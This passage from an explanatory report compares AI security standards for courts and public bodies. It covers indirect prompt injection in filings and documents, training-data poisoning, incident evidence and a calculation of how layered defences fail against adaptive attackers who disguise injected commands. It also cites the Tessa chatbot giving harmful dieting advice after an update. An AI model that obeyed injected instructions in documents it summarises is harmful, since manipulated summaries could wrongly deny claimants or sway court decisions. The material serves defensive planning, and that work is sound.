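| Binding? | No | Only through a law, policy or contract | Requires compliance with two wider policies | No, but EU laws apply separately |
| Who acts | Courts and judicial councils | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Government and public sector organisations | Technology and security chiefs, senior managers |
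| Injection | Separate suspect text, treat filings as untrusted, check outputs | Withstand attacks, clean inputs, limit permissions | Test security, filter content, validate answers | Test for injection, clean documents, control uploads |
| Poisoning | Check the origin and integrity of retrieval collections | Record the sources of public training data | Understand the risk and add safeguards | Validate training data and check its origin |
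| Suppliers | Put security terms in new contracts and phase in changes to old ones | Investigate suppliers and retest their models | Involve procurement staff from the start | Require component lists, incident deadlines and limits on data use |
| Staff | Train before and during use | Train according to role | Take courses and validate high-risk decisions | Train before granting access |

### How specific the standard is

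The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but not in its provisions, which require developers and operators to ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current language model could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, since people defeated every model in the public competition with 272,000 attempts. ETSI accepts elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. A supplier's claim to meet the standard therefore doesn't show that its product resists injection, and an agency still needs to ask which attacks the supplier tested.

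The provision on permissions is easier to check. It limits an AI system's access to other systems to what its function requires. An auditor can compare the tools a benefits assistant can use with the tasks it performs, and ask, for example, why an assistant that only writes summaries can send email.

The standard is more specific about poisoning. It recognises that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Developers must therefore document where public training data came from and how they used it, and should record at least its source, such as the web address, and when they collected it. If researchers later report a poisoned page, the developer can check whether that page was in the training set. Developers must also publish digital fingerprints of the model components they release. The records could show which models the 250-document attack reached, but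 neither measure prevents the attack.

An agency's duties depend on its role. A benefits office that buys a finished assistant is a system operator. If it has the model fine-tuned on past summaries, it may also become a developer, because the definition includes anyone responsible for adapting a model. It would then have to keep an audit trail of the data and prompts, train its technical staff in secure AI development and maintain a separate environment for the work. A small office may not realise that modest customisation adds these duties.

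ETSI also requires organisations that rely on people to control a risk to design, verify and maintain technical measures that make this human oversight effective. An office could not meet this requirement just by putting an "approve" button under each summary. It could check that reviewers catch errors by planting false summaries, as described earlier.

### Ireland's two examples

NCSC-IE works through two hypothetical projects. In the first, a department of about 500 people gives staff an AI assistant that can access only what they type or upload. Staff may not give it case files or personal data. They learn that the model processes everything in a file, including tracked changes and hidden text. They may upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected.

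That last instruction is unrealistic, because few people would check every layer of a long PDF for hidden text. CNJ's plan assigns this check to software, which is far better suited to it. The ban on case files does more to limit the damage, because it leaves less sensitive material exposed even if an injection succeeds.

The second project is a chatbot that answers the public's questions, with an internal version for caseworkers. The department cleans each guidance document before adding it to the collection, lets only authorised owners add documents, and gives the public and internal versions different material. Every answer cites its source, and the chatbot is not allowed to decide anyone's eligibility. The department can switch off each version separately. Removing suspicious text is more acceptable here than in a court because these documents are official guidance, not evidence submitted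 by a party. The department should still investigate how such text got into its guidance.

Both projects exclude live case files. This is sensible, but it means neither covers an assistant that reads documents from claimants, where the risk of injection is greatest. An Irish benefits office planning such an assistant could apply the general principles but would find more practical help in the Brazilian note.

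### Security from design to retirement

Secure by design means building security into a system from the first decision and maintaining it through operation and retirement. ETSI and NCSC-IE both divide a system's life into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

The easiest time to protect a system is often during design. If a benefits office decides then that its assistant will never send email, the office has no email permissions to police later. The UK government also tells departments to be open to concluding that AI is not the best solution. For example, a form that asks claimants to enter their income in a box may remove the need for a model to find it in a letter.

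During development, the office protects the model and its data from tampering. Before deployment, it tests the system against criteria it has already written down, which makes it harder to excuse a poor result because the launch date is close. It also needs a tested way to return to the previous arrangement.

Maintenance is easy to neglect because the supplier may change the model even when the office changes nothing. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended its chatbot Tessa after a move to generative AI led it to give harmful dieting advice. NCSC-IE attributes this to too little testing and risk assessment around the update. Results from earlier injection tests may not apply to an updated model, and ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test its security again.

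A retired system can also leak data. An office may close its assistant but leave behind a search index full of medical letters, or an account that can still open case files. NCSC-IE asks organisations to delete stored prompts, indexes and model weights, cancel all credentials and get suppliers to confirm that they have deleted their copies. The office should first decide which logs it must keep, since a manipulated decision may be discovered only after the system has gone.

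### Whether public bodies have the people to do it

NCSC-IE surveyed public bodies about their readiness. It invited 77 people and received 12 replies from eight departments and four agencies. Nine of the 12 had policies and some basic security controls. Six named a lack of skilled staff as a challenge, while only one named budget or resource constraints. Few of the organisations had monitoring designed for AI.

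These answers suggest that many bodies could meet the paperwork requirements but would struggle with the rest. A manager can adopt a policy or add a clause to a contract without much technical knowledge, but modelling threats, interpreting unusual logs and judging whether a supplier's test was demanding enough all require someone who knows how attacks work. Without AI-specific monitoring, an office may collect logs that would reveal an attack but never notice the attack. Hiring consultants to test the system before launch would help, but somebody still has to watch it afterwards.

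The respondents' plans could widen this gap. Seven of the 12 intended to try new AI tools in the following year, and three intended to introduce new security controls. This suggests that adoption is moving faster than security, but it does not show that most pilots will go unprotected, because the two groups may overlap and some respondents may already have had suitable controls.

Only 16% of the bodies surveyed responded, so the survey cannot establish how common these problems are. Even if the 12 that replied had been a random sample, the true share of bodies short of skilled staff could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Those that replied may also have been more interested in AI security than those that did not, in which case the rest could be less prepared. For small bodies, sharing services is more realistic than each hiring its own specialists. Respondents asked NCSC-IE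 for a checklist of essential controls, help with procurement and a list of approved tools.

### When an attack gets through

The standards assume that some attacks will succeed. ETSI requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan for each AI system. NCSC-IE adds that the organisation and the developer should agree in advance on named contacts and how they will work together, and that the organisation should know which regulators it may have to notify.

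CNJ gives the most useful list of evidence to preserve:

- the original document and a digital fingerprint of the suspect passage
- the versions of the model and its standing instructions, and the settings used
- the full input and output, the user and the purpose of the request
- the filters that reacted, the alerts they raised and the steps taken to contain the problem

If the court discovers the remark in the annex two months after the judgment, it can use the fingerprint to search for exact copies in other cases. It can also run the petition several times with the remark and several times without it and compare the results, as suggested earlier for hidden text in court archives.

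This test requires the same model. If the court uses an online service and the supplier has since replaced the model, a new run shows only how the replacement behaves. ETSI suggests that developers offer access to specific versions, but only as an example of how they might help operators deal with changes. A court or agency that wants to investigate old decisions should therefore require continued access, or at least a long notice period, in its contract.

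ETSI also says that developers and operators should help affected people contain and mitigate the effects of an incident. In a benefits office, this should include reopening decisions that relied on manipulated summaries, because restoring an earlier version of the assistant does not reverse the refusal of a family's claim.

### How much protection the layers add

A simple calculation shows the appeal of several layers. Suppose that a court receives 20 hostile filings. A filter stops 80% of them, the model obeys the instructions in 25% of the rest, and reviewers catch half of the resulting summaries. These rates are invented for illustration. If N is the number of filings, f the share the filter stops, m the share the model obeys and r the share reviewers catch, then the number that succeed is

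N × (1 − f) × m × (1 − r)

At these rates, 20 hostile filings lead to 20 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5 successful attacks, or one in every 40 filings. None of the three layers is very strong, but together they stop 97.5% of the attacks.

Now suppose the attacker keeps revising the filings. The filter stops only 20% of them, the model follows the instructions in 60% of the rest, and reviewers catch 5% of the summaries.

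| | First attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile filings | 20 | 20 |
| Left after the filter | 4 | 16 |
| Obeyed by the model | 1 | 9.6 |
| Missed by reviewers | 0.5 | about 9.1 |

There are now 18 times as many successful attacks, because the increases at each stage also multiply. Four times as many filings get past the filter, the model follows the injected instructions 2.4 times as often, and reviewers fail to catch this 1.9 times as often.

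A single change to the attack can weaken all three layers. If the attacker rewrites a crude command as an ordinary remark about the evidence, the filter is less likely to recognise it and the model may be more likely to follow it. The resulting summary also looks more natural to the reviewer. Reviewers may also check less carefully if they know that a filter has already approved the document.

A court that tests its layers separately can also overestimate their combined protection if they share a weakness. Suppose that 16 of 20 filings contain crude attacks and four contain well-disguised ones. The filter catches only the 16 crude attacks, or 80%. When tested without the filter, the model follows the instructions in five filings, or 25%: the four disguised ones and one crude one. Reviewers then examine 20 manipulated summaries, one based on each filing, and miss ten, including the four based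 on the disguised attacks.

Each layer has the same score as in the first calculation, so multiplying the scores again predicts 0.5 successful attacks. In fact, all four disguised attacks succeed, eight times as many as predicted. They pass the filter, the model obeys every one and the reviewers miss them all. The correct calculation uses the rates for attacks that have already passed the earlier layers:

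P(success) = P(passes filter) × P(model obeys | passes filter) × P(reviewer misses | passes filter and model obeys)

Here those probabilities are 0.2, 1 and 1, so four of the 20 attacks succeed. The separate tests gave 0.25 and 0.5 for the last two because they included crude attacks that the filter would have blocked.

A court can avoid this mistake by sending test filings through the whole process, with real reviewers at the end, and counting how many succeed. CNJ recommends testing the document-handling steps as well as the model, and warns that overly brief tests can create a false sense of security. If none of 20 test attacks succeeded, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 14%. The court would need about 300 tests without a success to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, and the result would apply only to attacks like those it had tried.

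Another layer helps most if it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. A second classifier trained on similar examples would probably miss many of the same disguised attacks. Software that lists the documents a summary fails to cite does not judge how an instruction is worded, so wording an attack more politely would not help it get through. If the software exposed half of the manipulated summaries that otherwise got through, the adaptive attacker's 9.1 successes would fall to about 4.6. The attacker could then make the summary cite the document but misrepresent it, and the court would need a reviewer who reads the document itself.
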